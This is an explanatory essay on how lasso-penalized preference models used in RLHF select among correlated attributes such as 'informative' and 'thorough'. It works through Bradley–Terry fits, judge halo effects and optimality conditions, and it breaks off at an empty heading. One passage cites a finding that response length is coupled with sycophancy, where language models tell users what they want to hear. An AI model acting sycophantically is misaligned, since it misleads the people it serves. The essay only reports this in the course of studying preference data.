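# How L1-Penalized Preference Models Choose Among Correlated Attributes

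## Preference models built from named attributes

A preference model is a statistical model that predicts which of two responses a person will prefer. Developers of AI assistants fit these models to large datasets of human choices, where a person reads a question and two candidate answers and picks one. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, they then train the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scores highly, so features that raise the score tend to appear in the assistant's behaviour.

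Most preference models are neural networks that take in text and output a single number. The number can predict choices well without showing which properties of the text produced it. A more readable kind of preference model assigns a weight to each named attribute, a property of the response such as "informative", "polite" or "thorough". Adding an L1 penalty (the lasso) shortens the list of attributes by setting some weights to exactly zero. But attributes often overlap in meaning and are correlated. The penalty then tends to keep one attribute and drop similar ones, which makes it unclear how much the remaining attribute reveals about the people whose choices the model predicts.

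### From two responses to a row of numbers

Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) built an early version in *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*. They chose 13 attributes by hand, including helpfulness, factuality and readability, and wrote a prompt for each that asked a language model to score a response from 1 to 10. Response length was the fourteenth attribute. They standardized each attribute to mean 0 and variance 1 over the training data. For each pair of responses, they then subtracted the second response's values from the first's, which gave a row of 14 attribute differences. The later steps use only these differences, not the text.

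One example from Go and colleagues is the question of what a person can create with Java. The first answer is a sentence explaining that Java is for making applications that run on a computer. The second is the single word "Robots". The table gives GPT-3.5's scores for both answers on five of the attributes, with the weights they fitted to HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human choices between assistant responses.

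| Attribute | First answer | Second answer | Difference | Weight | Difference × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 1.209 | 0.509 | 0.700 | 0.246 | 0.172 |
| Enough detail | 0.913 | −0.075 | 0.988 | 0.235 | 0.232 |
| Factuality | 1.690 | −0.569 | 2.259 | 0.187 | 0.422 |
| Readability | 0.559 | 0.559 | 0 | 0.184 | 0 |
| Takes context into account | 2.117 | −0.239 | 2.356 | 0.043 | 0.101 |

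The last column sums to 0.93. To turn that sum into a probability, Go and colleagues used logistic regression in the Bradley–Terry form. The Bradley–Terry model, which goes back to papers of 1929 and 1952, gives every competitor a strength and makes the chance that A beats B depend only on the gap between their strengths. Here the competitors are responses, and the strength of a response is the weighted sum of its attribute scores. With $d_j$ for the difference on attribute $j$ and $w_j$ for its weight,

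$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_j w_j d_j\Big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If we treat the nine attributes missing from the table as ties, the model gives the full sentence in the Java pair a $\sigma(0.93) \approx 72\%$ chance of beating "Robots". That seems low, but the weights have small effects. One standard deviation more helpfulness multiplies the odds by $e^{0.246}$, or about 1.28, when nothing else changes.

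The formula has no intercept, because a constant term would favour whichever response came first. Without one, swapping the two responses flips the sign of every difference, so a probability of 0.72 becomes 0.28. Epidemiologists use the same construction for matched data. *Sparse conditional logistic regression for analyzing large-scale matched data from epidemiological studies* describes software that fits a lasso logistic regression to differences, without an intercept.

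### Who names the attributes and who scores them

Go and colleagues named the attributes themselves and used a language model to score responses on them. In the same year, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, also used a language model for part of the naming. They had Claude 2 brainstorm candidate attributes, merged those with similar meanings, and asked GPT-4 to compare the two responses in each of 15,000 pairs on 23 attributes. For each attribute, GPT-4 answered +1, −1 or, for a tie, 0, which gave the difference between the responses directly, without scoring each one separately.

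*From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) describes a system that automates the whole chain. Given a collection of choice problems, such as moral dilemmas or choices between wines, a language model writes reasons for choosing each option, then condenses them into 10 or 15 named dimensions. One wine dimension is "floral aroma intensity", with Barolo at the low end and Riesling at the high end. Next, a language model compares pairs of options on each dimension, and a separate Bradley–Terry fit turns the results into scores. The system then learns to approximate those scores from a text embedding (a long list of numbers that represents the text). A person's choices determine the weights, through the same logistic formula as before. In two experiments, with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films, models restricted to the named dimensions predicted held-out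 choices better than models restricted to random directions in the embedding.

Researchers can also find the attributes first and name them afterwards. In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to find recurring differences between paired responses, then asked a language model to describe each one.

How much accuracy a readable model loses depends on the comparison. Sharma and colleagues reached 71.3% on held-out pairs, against roughly 72% for a 52-billion-parameter preference model with the same training data. Movva and colleagues found a wider gap. On a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1, their named attributes averaged 0.672 and a conventional neural preference model 0.766. Movva and colleagues had removed questions with objectively correct answers, so the two results do not conflict directly. In both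 studies, a few dozen named attributes capture a large part of what is predictable about these choices, which tempts people to read the weights as an explanation of the choices.

### The L1 penalty and the selected set

Suppose there are $n$ pairs and $p$ attributes. Let $y_i = +1$ if the person preferred the first response in pair $i$ and $y_i = -1$ if the person preferred the second, and let $d_{ij}$ be the difference on attribute $j$. The L1-penalized preference model has the weights that minimize

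$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log\Big(1+\exp\big(-y_i \textstyle\sum_j w_j d_{ij}\big)\Big) \;+\; \lambda \sum_{j=1}^{p} |w_j|.$$

For each pair, the first term measures misfit as minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the person's actual choice. The second term is the penalty, and the penalty strength $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts relative to misfit. At $\lambda = 0$ the fit is ordinary logistic regression, and in practice every attribute gets some weight. As $\lambda$ grows, more weights usually become exactly zero, until all of them are. The attributes with nonzero weights at a given $\lambda$ form the selected set. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *High-dimensional covariate-assisted ranking*, use the same kind of objective for rankings of several competitors, with horse races as their application, and allow more candidate attributes than observed comparisons.

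Standardizing attributes matters more in an L1-penalized model than in an unpenalized one. Rescaling an attribute from a 10-point to a 100-point range divides the weight needed for the same predictions by ten, which also divides the penalty on that weight by ten. Without a common scale, the choice of units would affect which attributes keep nonzero weights.

The L1 penalty also has a Bayesian interpretation. Sharma and colleagues placed a Laplace prior on each weight, which peaks sharply at zero and whose log density falls in proportion to $|w_j|$. The most probable weights given this prior and the data are the L1-penalized solution with $\lambda = 1/(nb)$, where $n$ is the number of pairs and $b$ is the width of the prior. They used $b = 0.01$ and 15,000 pairs, which gives a $\lambda$ of about 0.007. But they reported the middle of the range of plausible weights instead of the most probable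 point, so their method shrinks weights but does not select a subset of attributes.

Go and colleagues use cross-validation, which compares settings by their accuracy on held-out data, to choose between an L1 penalty (lasso) and a penalty on squared weights (ridge). All 14 of their published weights on HH-RLHF are non-zero. Wojtowicz and colleagues use ridge, which keeps every weight non-zero. The lasso, by contrast, "will pick one of the correlated variables and ignore the rest", according to *Evaluation of Forensic Data Using Logistic Regression-Based Classification Methods*.

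Researchers who do use the lasso often report the selected attributes as their finding. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo fitted a lasso model to people's overall ratings of responses, with ten types of error as the inputs, and reported that six of the ten contribute. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) uses a lasso model to predict how people rate forecasters' written explanations. It lists 13 text patterns with non-zero weights, plus a measure of length, and the resulting score correlates with the average human rating at 0.74. "Fact based" has a weight of 0.133, and "second level reasoning" has a weight of 0.005. Readers will naturally take such a list as a ranking of what the raters valued. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026) applies the lasso to a language model's choices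 instead of a person's, and keeps the 32 of 128 learned attributes that best predict them.

### Why people want few attributes

The plainest reason is that a person can read six weights and think about them, and cannot do much with six hundred.

A second reason to select attributes is overfitting. With enough attributes, some will match the choices in the training data by luck, and their weights will make predictions on new pairs worse. Liu and colleagues give this as a reason to select, but warn that leaving attributes out can throw away information. Overfitting is a real danger when there are many attributes and few choices, as when Wojtowicz and colleagues fit one person's preferences from an embedding with 4,096 coordinates. There is little evidence of it with a dozen or so attributes and thousands of pairs. Go and colleagues used preference models with different numbers of attributes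 to pick the best of 16 responses, and had Claude 2 compare each pick with a random response from the same 16. The pick won 75.4% of the time with six attributes and 74.2% with all fourteen. This difference is well within the standard errors, which are more than three points.

The third reason is the belief that someone choosing between two options attends to only a few of their differences. Wojtowicz and colleagues adopt this as a working assumption. Their example is a student who picks Brown University over Penn State, probably because of its small classes and surely not because it comes earlier in the alphabet. *PrefPalette* (Li, Sclar and colleagues, 2025) draws on psychological research on multi-attribute choice, in which people break options down into attributes and weigh them differently in different contexts. That research supports using attributes but does not by itself show that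 people use only a few, and *PrefPalette* uses 19.

Data on preferences between responses do not settle whether people choose on the basis of only a few attributes. *Learning interpretable descriptions of human preferences* reports that 5 to 10 concepts account for much of the preference signal in each of six datasets. This result is ambiguous because, if attributes are correlated, a few can stand in for many, and a short list will predict choices well even when people attend to many attributes. For *Learning a Canonical Basis of Human Preferences from Binary Ratings* (2025), 50 people judged why others had preferred one response to another. They picked reasons from a list of 21 categories and used "other reason(s)" only 8.35% of the time. This tests whether the list is complete, but it gives little evidence of how many categories influenced any one chooser.

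### Two attributes that move together

Two attribute differences are correlated when a response that beats its rival on one attribute tends to beat it on the other as well. For standardized differences the correlation is the average of their product,

$$\rho_{jk} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_{ij}\,d_{ik},$$

which runs from −1 to 1. Go and colleagues wanted attributes without too much overlap, and the ones they chose still turned out to have mostly positive correlations.

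"Informative" and "thorough" are an example of two correlated attributes. Sharma and colleagues included similar attributes in their list, where an informative response gives useful, relevant and interesting information, and a "rigorous" one is, among other things, thorough and exhaustive. Let $d_{i1}$ be the difference in informativeness in pair $i$ and $d_{i2}$ the difference in thoroughness, both standardized after the subtraction. Let their correlation be $\rho = 0.95$, a value assumed for illustration. The labels $y_i$ are +1 and −1 as before.

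At a correlation of 0.95, each difference accounts for about 90% of the variance of the other. If the two differences follow a joint normal distribution, the more informative response is the less thorough one in about one pair in ten, since $\arccos(0.95)/\pi \approx 0.10$. A person who cares only about information will therefore make much the same choices as a person who cares only about thoroughness.

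Suppose the L1-penalized fit gives "informative" a weight of 0 and "thorough" a weight of 0.8, so that it selects only "thorough". Swapping the two weights would change the weighted sum for a typical pair by about 0.25, enough to shift a predicted probability of 50% by about six percentage points. A model with the opposite explanation would therefore make nearly the same predictions. The labelers may have cared only about thoroughness. They may equally have wanted information, which thorough responses happen to contain, or valued both, or responded to another quality that raises both scores.

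Researchers commonly read more into a zero weight than that. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025), which uses an L1-penalized logistic regression to predict whether a model's answer is correct, treats features with zero weight as less relevant to the prediction and the size of the other weights as a direct measure of relative importance. By that reading, informativeness hardly matters to the people in the example. But it is unclear what we can learn about them from a model that reports only "thorough".

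## Why the attributes of a response are correlated

The correlation of 0.95 between "informative" and "thorough" was an assumption, but correlations of about that size occur in real scores. Two attribute names may mean nearly the same thing. A judge's overall impression of a response may affect every score the judge gives it. Language models may produce certain properties together, and some attributes include others. The cause determines whether a better list of attributes, a different way of scoring, or different responses would lower the correlation.

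### Near-synonyms in the list

A language model that brainstorms attributes can easily produce several names for one property. *Not All Criteria Matter* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects rubrics, which are lists of criteria that a response either meets or fails. In one case, a response that explains both the benefits and the drawbacks of longer hours loses to a less informative one because three overlapping criteria each give the weaker response credit for making a recommendation. A fitted preference model can avoid the triple credit by dividing one weight among the three criteria, but the data do little to determine how to divide it.

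Arnaudo, Bennouna and Martin (2026), in *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models*, measured how much a brainstormed list overlaps. They used debates from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and mark the replies that changed their mind. GPT-5.4 proposed 16 attributes from a description of the task, without reading any debates. For comparison, Arnaudo and colleagues had a language model describe the differences between pairs of real exchanges, grouped those descriptions into 29 attributes, and kept the 16 with the most reliable scores. They then scored 1,600 other exchanges on both lists and computed the participation ratio, which estimates how many uncorrelated dimensions a set of attributes spans. If $\ell_1, \dots, \ell_p$ are the eigenvalues of the correlation matrix,

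$$\text{participation ratio} = \frac{\left(\sum_j \ell_j\right)^2}{\sum_j \ell_j^2}.$$

The ratio is $p$ when all $p$ attributes are uncorrelated and 1 when they are all copies of each other. The 16 brainstormed attributes spanned about four dimensions, while the 16 drawn from the data spanned six to eight, depending on the scoring method. The same model scored both lists on the same exchanges, so the difference must come from the choice of attributes.

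Sixteen attributes can reduce to four dimensions even when no two are near-duplicates. If every pair of attributes has the same correlation $\rho$, the ratio for $p$ attributes is $p/(1+(p-1)\rho^2)$, so a $\rho$ of only 0.45 reduces 16 attributes to four dimensions. This overlap is hard to detect from predictive accuracy. An L1-penalized logistic regression picked the successful reply in 61.3% of held-out pairs using the brainstormed list and 62.1% using the list drawn from the data, with margins of error above three points.

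Movva and colleagues try to prevent redundancy while learning the attributes. They use a sparse autoencoder, a network that reconstructs its input from a few active features. The input is the difference between the embeddings of two responses. Only about four of the network's 32 features are active for any given pair, so using two for the same property leaves fewer to represent the other differences between the responses. Movva and colleagues also let features take negative values. In a version with only positive values, the network learned many properties twice, once for their presence in the first response and once for their presence in the second.

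When Movva and colleagues raised the number of features from 32 to 128, the share that were both accurately described and distinct in meaning fell from 39.3% to 29.2%, averaged over seven datasets, and predictions did not improve. (Another of their comparisons gives a higher share for the smaller network, 18 out of 32.) However, the smaller network can miss many distinct features. On one dataset it produced 24, compared with 72 when there were 128 features. Features with distinct meanings can still be strongly correlated.

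### One judge, one impression

A teacher who likes an essay may give it high marks for both grammar and argument without looking closely at either. Psychologists call this the halo effect, and Edward Thorndike documented it in human ratings in 1920. The effect makes the scores correlated even if the properties they are meant to measure are not.

Language models that score responses, usually called judges, often give very similar scores on different criteria. *When Judgment Becomes Noise* (Feuer, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) tested four judges on Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions. Each judge compared a model's answer with a baseline answer on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, then gave an overall verdict, all in one output. Although the prompt told the judges not to mix criteria, the rank correlation averaged over the four judges was above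 0.93 for most pairs of criteria.

Halo is probably only part of the reason. The models under comparison ranged from GPT-4 down to OPT-125m, a very small model from 2022 that would do badly on almost any criterion, so even a perfect judge's scores would be correlated across criteria. The prompt also linked two criteria directly by telling judges that short answers typically score higher on both correctness and conciseness. When Feuer and colleagues had some criteria scored in isolation, the scores changed a great deal but the ranking of the models stayed largely the same. They take this as evidence that scoring everything at once did not cause the problem. However, real differences in quality between the models would also keep the ranking stable, so this test cannot show how much of the correlation is halo.

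*LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) measured halo separately, using the grades that 12 language models gave 977 Portuguese essays on five competencies. After a statistical model accounted for the quality of each essay, the difficulty of each competency and the severity of each judge, any remaining correlation between competencies counted as halo. Scoring each competency in a separate call halved the halo. It is less clear whether language models show more halo than people. A first comparison suggested that their halo was at or above the range for trained human raters, but a check that used the same scoring instrument for both found no credible excess.

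*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) judges each criterion separately in its main method, for the same reason. Attributes can still be correlated when each is scored in a separate call. Go and colleagues used a separate prompt for each attribute and found mostly positive correlations.

Testing a judge directly requires texts whose true properties are known. Arnaudo and colleagues generated 200 cover letters for a security engineering job and planted 18 properties in them, including years of experience, number of programming languages and prestige of the applicant's school. They drew the properties to be nearly independent of each other and limited their correlation with length. A substantial correlation between the score for one property and the planted value of another therefore indicates an error in discovering or scoring the attributes. They call the average of these correlations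 leakage.

Leakage was 0.090 with the paper's own method, which combines many pairwise comparisons. It was 0.109 when GPT-5.4 read all the letters and named the attributes, and a smaller model scored them. Averaging the scores of several agents raised leakage to 0.118. Averaging removes random errors but keeps the errors all the agents share, which may be why it did not help.

These numbers are small. Two unrelated lists of 200 numbers have an average absolute correlation of about 0.06, so a judge can keep some properties largely separate. But a judge can read years of experience directly from a letter, while completeness and correctness require an overall assessment, which leaves more room for halo. The leakage figure also excludes attributes that blended several planted properties. It covers only those that tracked a single property, which were 13 of the 21 attributes GPT-5.4 named when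 it read all the letters.

### Properties that language models produce together

Sometimes the scores are right and the properties really do occur together. A model that writes a longer answer usually has more to organise, so it adds headings and lists. One attribute that Movva and colleagues tested across datasets combines length and structure: "provides a long, heavily structured response with headings, lists, and stylistic formatting". Undesirable properties can be linked too. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) found a coupling between length and sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in responses from eight language models.

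How developers generate the responses also affects which attributes vary. Movva and colleagues compared two datasets whose annotators received the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's developers sampled responses from 21 models, and the responses differed in style, tone and whether they refused to answer. Community Alignment's developers asked a single model for four responses with diverse values, and the responses differed more in topic and less in style. A preference model fitted to Community Alignment therefore has less information about style, however many pairs the dataset contains.

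Length needs particular care because it is correlated with so many other attributes. Movva and colleagues include the difference in word count in the regression when they estimate how much each feature matters. Without it, they report, "length-like" features emerge as apparent preferences. Suppose one standard deviation of extra length adds 0.5 to the log-odds of winning, length and the use of headings have a correlation of 0.6, and nobody cares about headings. A model that omits length will then give headings a weight of roughly $0.5 \times 0.6 = 0.3$. Including length fixes this but changes the meaning of the other weights. The weight on "thorough" then measures how much people prefer the more thorough of two equally long responses, and leaves out whatever they like about thoroughness that takes more words.

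Correlations also change when the responses come from better models. HelpSteer and its successor HelpSteer2 are public datasets in which people rated responses on five attributes, from 0 to 4. HelpSteer2 contains 21,362 responses, mostly from stronger models. The paper *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) gives each attribute's correlation with helpfulness in both datasets.

| Attribute | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer | Correlation with helpfulness, HelpSteer2 |
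|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.853 | 0.943 |
| Coherence | 0.635 | 0.498 |
| Complexity | 0.236 | 0.181 |
| Verbosity | 0.256 | 0.060 |

Coherence probably became a weaker predictor because nearly all the newer responses are coherent. Their average coherence is 3.64 out of 4, and an attribute that hardly varies cannot predict much. The developers also changed the rating process, from one annotator per response to at least three, so the change in models may not account for the whole shift. But less noisy ratings should raise correlations, and three of the four fell.

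### Attributes that contain other attributes

"Correctness" and "helpfulness" aren't synonyms, but their correlation of 0.943 is about as high as the one assumed for "informative" and "thorough". Wang and colleagues suggest that once every response is coherent, factual accuracy becomes the deciding factor in how helpful it is. On that reading, helpfulness is a composite attribute, an overall judgment that includes correctness. "Overall quality" would be an even clearer example of a composite attribute.

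The halo effect may also contribute, since the same people rated both helpfulness and correctness. Agreement between annotators was about 0.79 for each attribute, so averaging three ratings gives a reliability of about $3(0.79)/(1+2(0.79)) \approx 0.92$. If annotators' errors on helpfulness were independent of their errors on correctness, the correlation between the two averages could not be much higher than 0.92. The actual correlation is slightly higher, which suggests that some of the errors are shared. This calculation is rough because the agreement statistic is not exactly a correlation.

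A composite can be completely redundant without being strongly correlated with any single part. Arnaudo and colleagues deliberately included one in their cover letters, "skill coverage", which summarises several individual skills. They left it out when counting how many properties each method recovered. If such a composite is the average of six independent skills that vary equally, its correlation with each skill is $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$, which would not stand out in a table of correlations. But the six skills together determine the composite exactly, so spreading its weight over them would not change a preference model's predictions.

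### What to compute before fitting

A preference model depends on the correlations between attribute differences, which can be quite different from the correlations between raw scores like those in HelpSteer2. Part of a raw score depends on the question. An easy question may get two answers that are both accurate and readable, while a hard question gets two that are neither. This makes accuracy and readability correlated across the dataset but gives no information about which answer to prefer. Subtracting one response's scores from the other's removes the question's contribution. Suppose half the variance of each score comes from the question and half from the individual response. If the correlation is 0.8 between the question parts and 0.2 between the response parts, the raw scores have a correlation of 0.5 and the differences have a correlation of only 0.2. Raw scores can also be less correlated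 than the differences.

Pairwise correlations cannot detect a composite like skill coverage, but the variance inflation factor can. To compute it for attribute $j$, regress its difference on the differences of all the other attributes. If $R_j^2$ is the share of variance that they explain,

$$\mathrm{VIF}_j = \frac{1}{1-R_j^2}.$$

With two attributes, $R_j^2$ is $\rho^2$. For "informative" and "thorough" it is $0.95^2 = 0.9025$, so the variance inflation factor is $1/(1 - 0.9025) \approx 10.3$. In an ordinary regression without a penalty, each weight has about ten times the variance it would have if the attributes were uncorrelated, and its standard error is about 3.2 times as large. For the composite of six skills, $R_j^2$ is 1 and the factor is infinite.

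The condition number describes the whole set of attributes at once, and is the largest eigenvalue of the correlation matrix divided by the smallest. Some software reports the square root of this ratio. For two standardized attributes with a positive correlation, the eigenvalues are $1+\rho$ and $1-\rho$. The larger measures how much the pairs vary when both attributes favour the same response, and the smaller how much they vary when the attributes favour different responses. At $\rho = 0.95$ the eigenvalues are 1.95 and 0.05, so the condition number is 39.

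| Correlation between two attribute differences | Variance inflation factor | Increase in standard error | Condition number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1.3 | 1.2 times | 3 |
| 0.80 | 2.8 | 1.7 times | 9 |
| 0.90 | 5.3 | 2.3 times | 19 |
| 0.95 | 10.3 | 3.2 times | 39 |
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 7.1 times | 199 |

Both measures get worse as more attributes overlap. If every pair of the five criteria in the study by Feuer and colleagues had a correlation of exactly 0.93, each criterion would have a variance inflation factor of 11.5, compared with 7.4 for two criteria at the same correlation. The condition number would be 67, and the five criteria would span only about 1.1 dimensions by the participation ratio. When the smallest eigenvalue is exactly zero, many different sets of weights give identical predictions, and collecting more similar data cannot distinguish them. Lamparth and colleagues exclude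 this case by assuming that no attribute is an exact combination of the others.

The harm from a variance inflation factor of 10 depends on the number of pairs. When most predicted probabilities are near 50%, the standard error of a weight in an unpenalized logistic regression is about $2\sqrt{\mathrm{VIF}/n}$. With 500 pairs, the standard error is 0.29 for "informative" and "thorough", which is too large to estimate with much precision how a total weight of 0.8 divides between them. With the 15,000 pairs that Sharma and colleagues used, it falls to 0.05, which is small enough to tell the two attributes apart if the scores measure them accurately. Scoring errors can make them hard to tell apart even in a large dataset. At a correlation of 0.95, the gap between the two standardized differences has a variance of only 0.1, so modest errors in the scores can account for much of it.

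These diagnostics measure the overlap but don't identify its cause. To check for halo, one judge can score informativeness and a different judge can score thoroughness. If the correlation falls well below its value with a single judge, the single judge's impression probably produced part of it, although noisier scores from the second judge would also lower it. Having both judges score thoroughness and measuring their agreement can separate these explanations. If they agree closely and the correlation between the two attributes is still near 0.95, either the responses really combine the two properties or both judges understand the two words in the same way. Reading the roughly one pair in ten where one response scores higher on informativeness and the other on thoroughness can help decide between these.

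## Why the L1 penalty keeps one of two correlated attributes

Once a preference model has a weight for "informative", adding one for "thorough" improves the fit only slightly, often by less than the penalty on the second weight. Two identical attributes are the easiest case to work through, but also the only case where people's choices have no influence on which attribute the model keeps.

### Identical attributes

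Squared error is easier to handle than the logistic loss, so the calculations here use the weights that minimize

$$\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big(y_i-\sum_j w_j d_{ij}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_j |w_j|.$$

The data enter this objective through the correlations between attributes and through the label covariance of each attribute,

$$c_j=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_i d_{ij}.$$

Because $y_i$ is +1 or −1, the product $y_i d_{ij}$ is the preferred response's score minus the rejected one's. A label covariance of 0.50 for "informative" therefore means the preferred response scores half a standard deviation higher on informativeness on average.

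Suppose "informative" and "thorough" have the same difference in every pair. The weighted sum is then $(w_1+w_2)\,d_{i1}$, so the misfit depends only on the total weight. The penalty depends on $|w_1|+|w_2|$, which is the same for every split of a given total unless the two weights have opposite signs. NYU's teaching slides *Lasso, Ridge, and Elastic Net* (2023) illustrate this by comparing several splits of one total, and the table does the same for a total weight of 0.30.

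| First weight | Second weight | Sum of absolute weights | Sum of squared weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.090 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.045 |
| 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.050 |
| −0.10 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.170 |

The first three rows are equally good under an L1 penalty, and so is every other split of 0.30 into two non-negative parts. They tie only because the two attributes are on the same scale. If the second attribute were always exactly twice the first, the L1 solution would put all the weight on the second.

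With standardized attributes, the solver breaks the tie. Coordinate descent, a common solver that the R package glmnet uses for linear and logistic models, updates one weight at a time while holding the others fixed. For squared error, each update computes the attribute's covariance with the residual left by the other attributes, moves it towards zero by $\lambda$ without crossing zero, and uses the result as the new weight.

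Suppose two identical attributes, "informative" and "thorough", each have a covariance of 0.50 with the label, and $\lambda$ is 0.20. Starting from zero, the weight on "informative" becomes 0.50 − 0.20 = 0.30. That leaves a covariance of 0.50 − 0.30 = 0.20 for "thorough", and subtracting 0.20 gives a weight of zero. Further updates change nothing. If "thorough" had been the first column in the data file, its weight would have been 0.30 and the weight on "informative" would have been zero.

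Other solvers can give different answers. *Least Angle Regression* (Efron and colleagues, 2004) introduced LARS, an algorithm that traces the lasso solution as $\lambda$ falls. In *The Lasso Problem and Uniqueness*, Tibshirani (2012) extended LARS to handle duplicates and proved that the extended version finds the lasso solution with the smallest sum of squared weights. For two identical attributes, that solution splits the weight equally, 0.15 each. Analysts with the same data and $\lambda$ could therefore report "informative", "thorough" or both, and all would have minimized the objective correctly.

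Kremers (2024), in *Lasso and Ridge, Model and Coefficient stability*, tested this with glmnet on 100 simulated observations of 15 predictors. The first predictor had a lasso weight of 0.870. When a copy of it was added as the last column, the original had a weight of 0.819 and the copy 0.051, which still sum to 0.870. The copy probably got a small share because the solver updates the weights of the 14 other predictors after the original's and before the copy's, which can leave some variation for the copy to explain.

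### When the solution is unique

Tibshirani also showed that, for a given $\lambda$ above zero, the lasso has either one solution or infinitely many. If there are infinitely many, they all make the same predictions on the training data and have the same sum of absolute weights. No attribute can have a positive weight in one solution and a negative weight in another, but the solutions can select different attributes. In an example with five observations and ten variables, one algorithm gave the fourth variable a weight of 0.497, while another gave it zero and added about 0.249 to each of two other weights.

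We would expect those numbers if the fourth variable were the average of the other two, which would make it a composite, like "skill coverage" in the cover letters of Arnaudo and colleagues. After standardization, the L1 penalty is usually smaller for a composite than for its components. Suppose six independent skills each have a weight of $a$. The standardized composite is their sum divided by $\sqrt{6}$, so a weight of $\sqrt{6}\,a$ on the composite alone gives the same predictions and reduces the penalty from $6a\lambda$ to about $2.45a\lambda$. An L1-penalized model therefore tends to select a broad attribute such as "overall quality" over the specific attributes that make it up, even though the specific ones are more informative about what people want.

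Tibshirani shows that the solution is unique if no attribute is an exact linear combination of the others. It is also unique with probability one if the attribute values come from a continuous probability distribution, even when there are more attributes than pairs. Both results also hold for logistic regression.

Scores from language models are often discrete. GPT-4's comparisons for Sharma and colleagues took only the values −1, 0 and +1. In a variant of Wojtowicz and colleagues' system, a language model gives each option a whole number from 0 to 5, so the difference between two options can take only 11 values. In a small dataset, two attributes can therefore have the same difference for every pair. If two near-synonyms have a 95% chance of receiving the same difference for any one pair, independently of the other pairs, they match in all of 20 pairs about 36% of the time. Across 15,000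 pairs, an exact match almost certainly means that someone entered the same attribute twice.

### The optimality conditions

When the correlation $\rho$ between two attributes is below 1, the data determine which attribute the model keeps. To see how, define the residual covariance of an attribute as its covariance with the part of the labels that the current weights leave unexplained. For standardized attributes it is

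$$r_j=c_j-\sum_k \rho_{jk}w_k,$$

where $\rho_{jj}=1$. A set of weights minimizes the L1-penalized objective exactly when every attribute satisfies

$$r_j=\lambda\,\mathrm{sign}(w_j)\ \text{ if } w_j\neq 0,\qquad |r_j|\le\lambda\ \text{ if } w_j=0.$$

These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions, the standard test for a minimum in problems of this kind. The residual covariance is the rate at which misfit falls as the weight increases, and $\lambda$ is the rate at which the penalty rises. If an attribute has a positive weight, the two rates must be equal, since otherwise a slightly larger or smaller weight would lower the objective. An attribute's weight stays at zero when increasing it from zero would raise the penalty at least as fast as it reduces misfit.

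Suppose $c_1$ is larger than $c_2$, both are positive, and only the first attribute has a weight so far. Its condition gives $w_1=c_1-\lambda$. The other attribute's residual covariance is then $c_2-\rho(c_1-\lambda)$, and it enters with a positive weight only if this exceeds $\lambda$. Rearranging gives the entry rule:

$$\lambda<\frac{c_2-\rho c_1}{1-\rho}.$$

In the running example, suppose the label covariances are 0.50 for "informative" and 0.48 for "thorough", with a correlation of 0.95 as before. The threshold is then (0.48 − 0.475)/0.05 = 0.10. At $\lambda=0.20$, the weight on "informative" is 0.30, and the residual covariance for "thorough" is 0.48 − 0.95 × 0.30 = 0.195. This is just below $\lambda$, so "thorough" gets zero weight. The fitted model contains only "informative", even though preferred responses are nearly as far ahead on thoroughness as on informativeness. If the two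 label covariances were swapped, the model would contain only "thorough".

The order of the columns no longer affects the answer, though it can affect how long the solver takes. If coordinate descent starts with "thorough", the weights after one round are 0.28 for "thorough" and 0.034 for "informative". Each later round moves some weight from "thorough" to "informative", and "thorough" reaches zero in the twentieth round. An analyst who stopped the solver before then would report both attributes.

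The table keeps the label covariances at 0.50 and 0.48 and varies the correlation.

| Correlation | "Thorough" enters when λ is below | Weight on "informative" at λ = 0.20 | Weight on "thorough" at λ = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.05 |
| 0.95 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0 |

Most of the change happens at high correlations. Writing the threshold in another way shows why:

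$$\frac{c_2-\rho c_1}{1-\rho}=c_1-\frac{c_1-c_2}{1-\rho}.$$

"Informative" enters the model when $\lambda$ falls below $c_1$, but "thorough" enters only after $\lambda$ has fallen further, by the gap in label covariance divided by $1-\rho$. At a correlation of 0.95, this division multiplies the gap by 20. A gap of 0.02, which would hardly matter between uncorrelated attributes, lowers the $\lambda$ at which "thorough" enters from 0.50 to 0.10. But if the gap were below 0.015, both attributes would have nonzero weights at $\lambda=0.20$, so the L1 penalty does not always remove one of them, even at this correlation.

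At a correlation of 0.96 the threshold is zero. Above that, "thorough" cannot enter with a positive weight at any penalty strength, but it can enter with a negative one. At a correlation of 0.99, "informative" alone would predict a label covariance of 0.495 for "thorough", more than the actual 0.48. When $\lambda$ falls below about 0.0075, the model gives "thorough" a negative weight to correct the difference. A reader might conclude from this weight that people dislike thoroughness, although the responses they prefer are on average almost half a standard deviation more thorough.

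### Which attribute enters first

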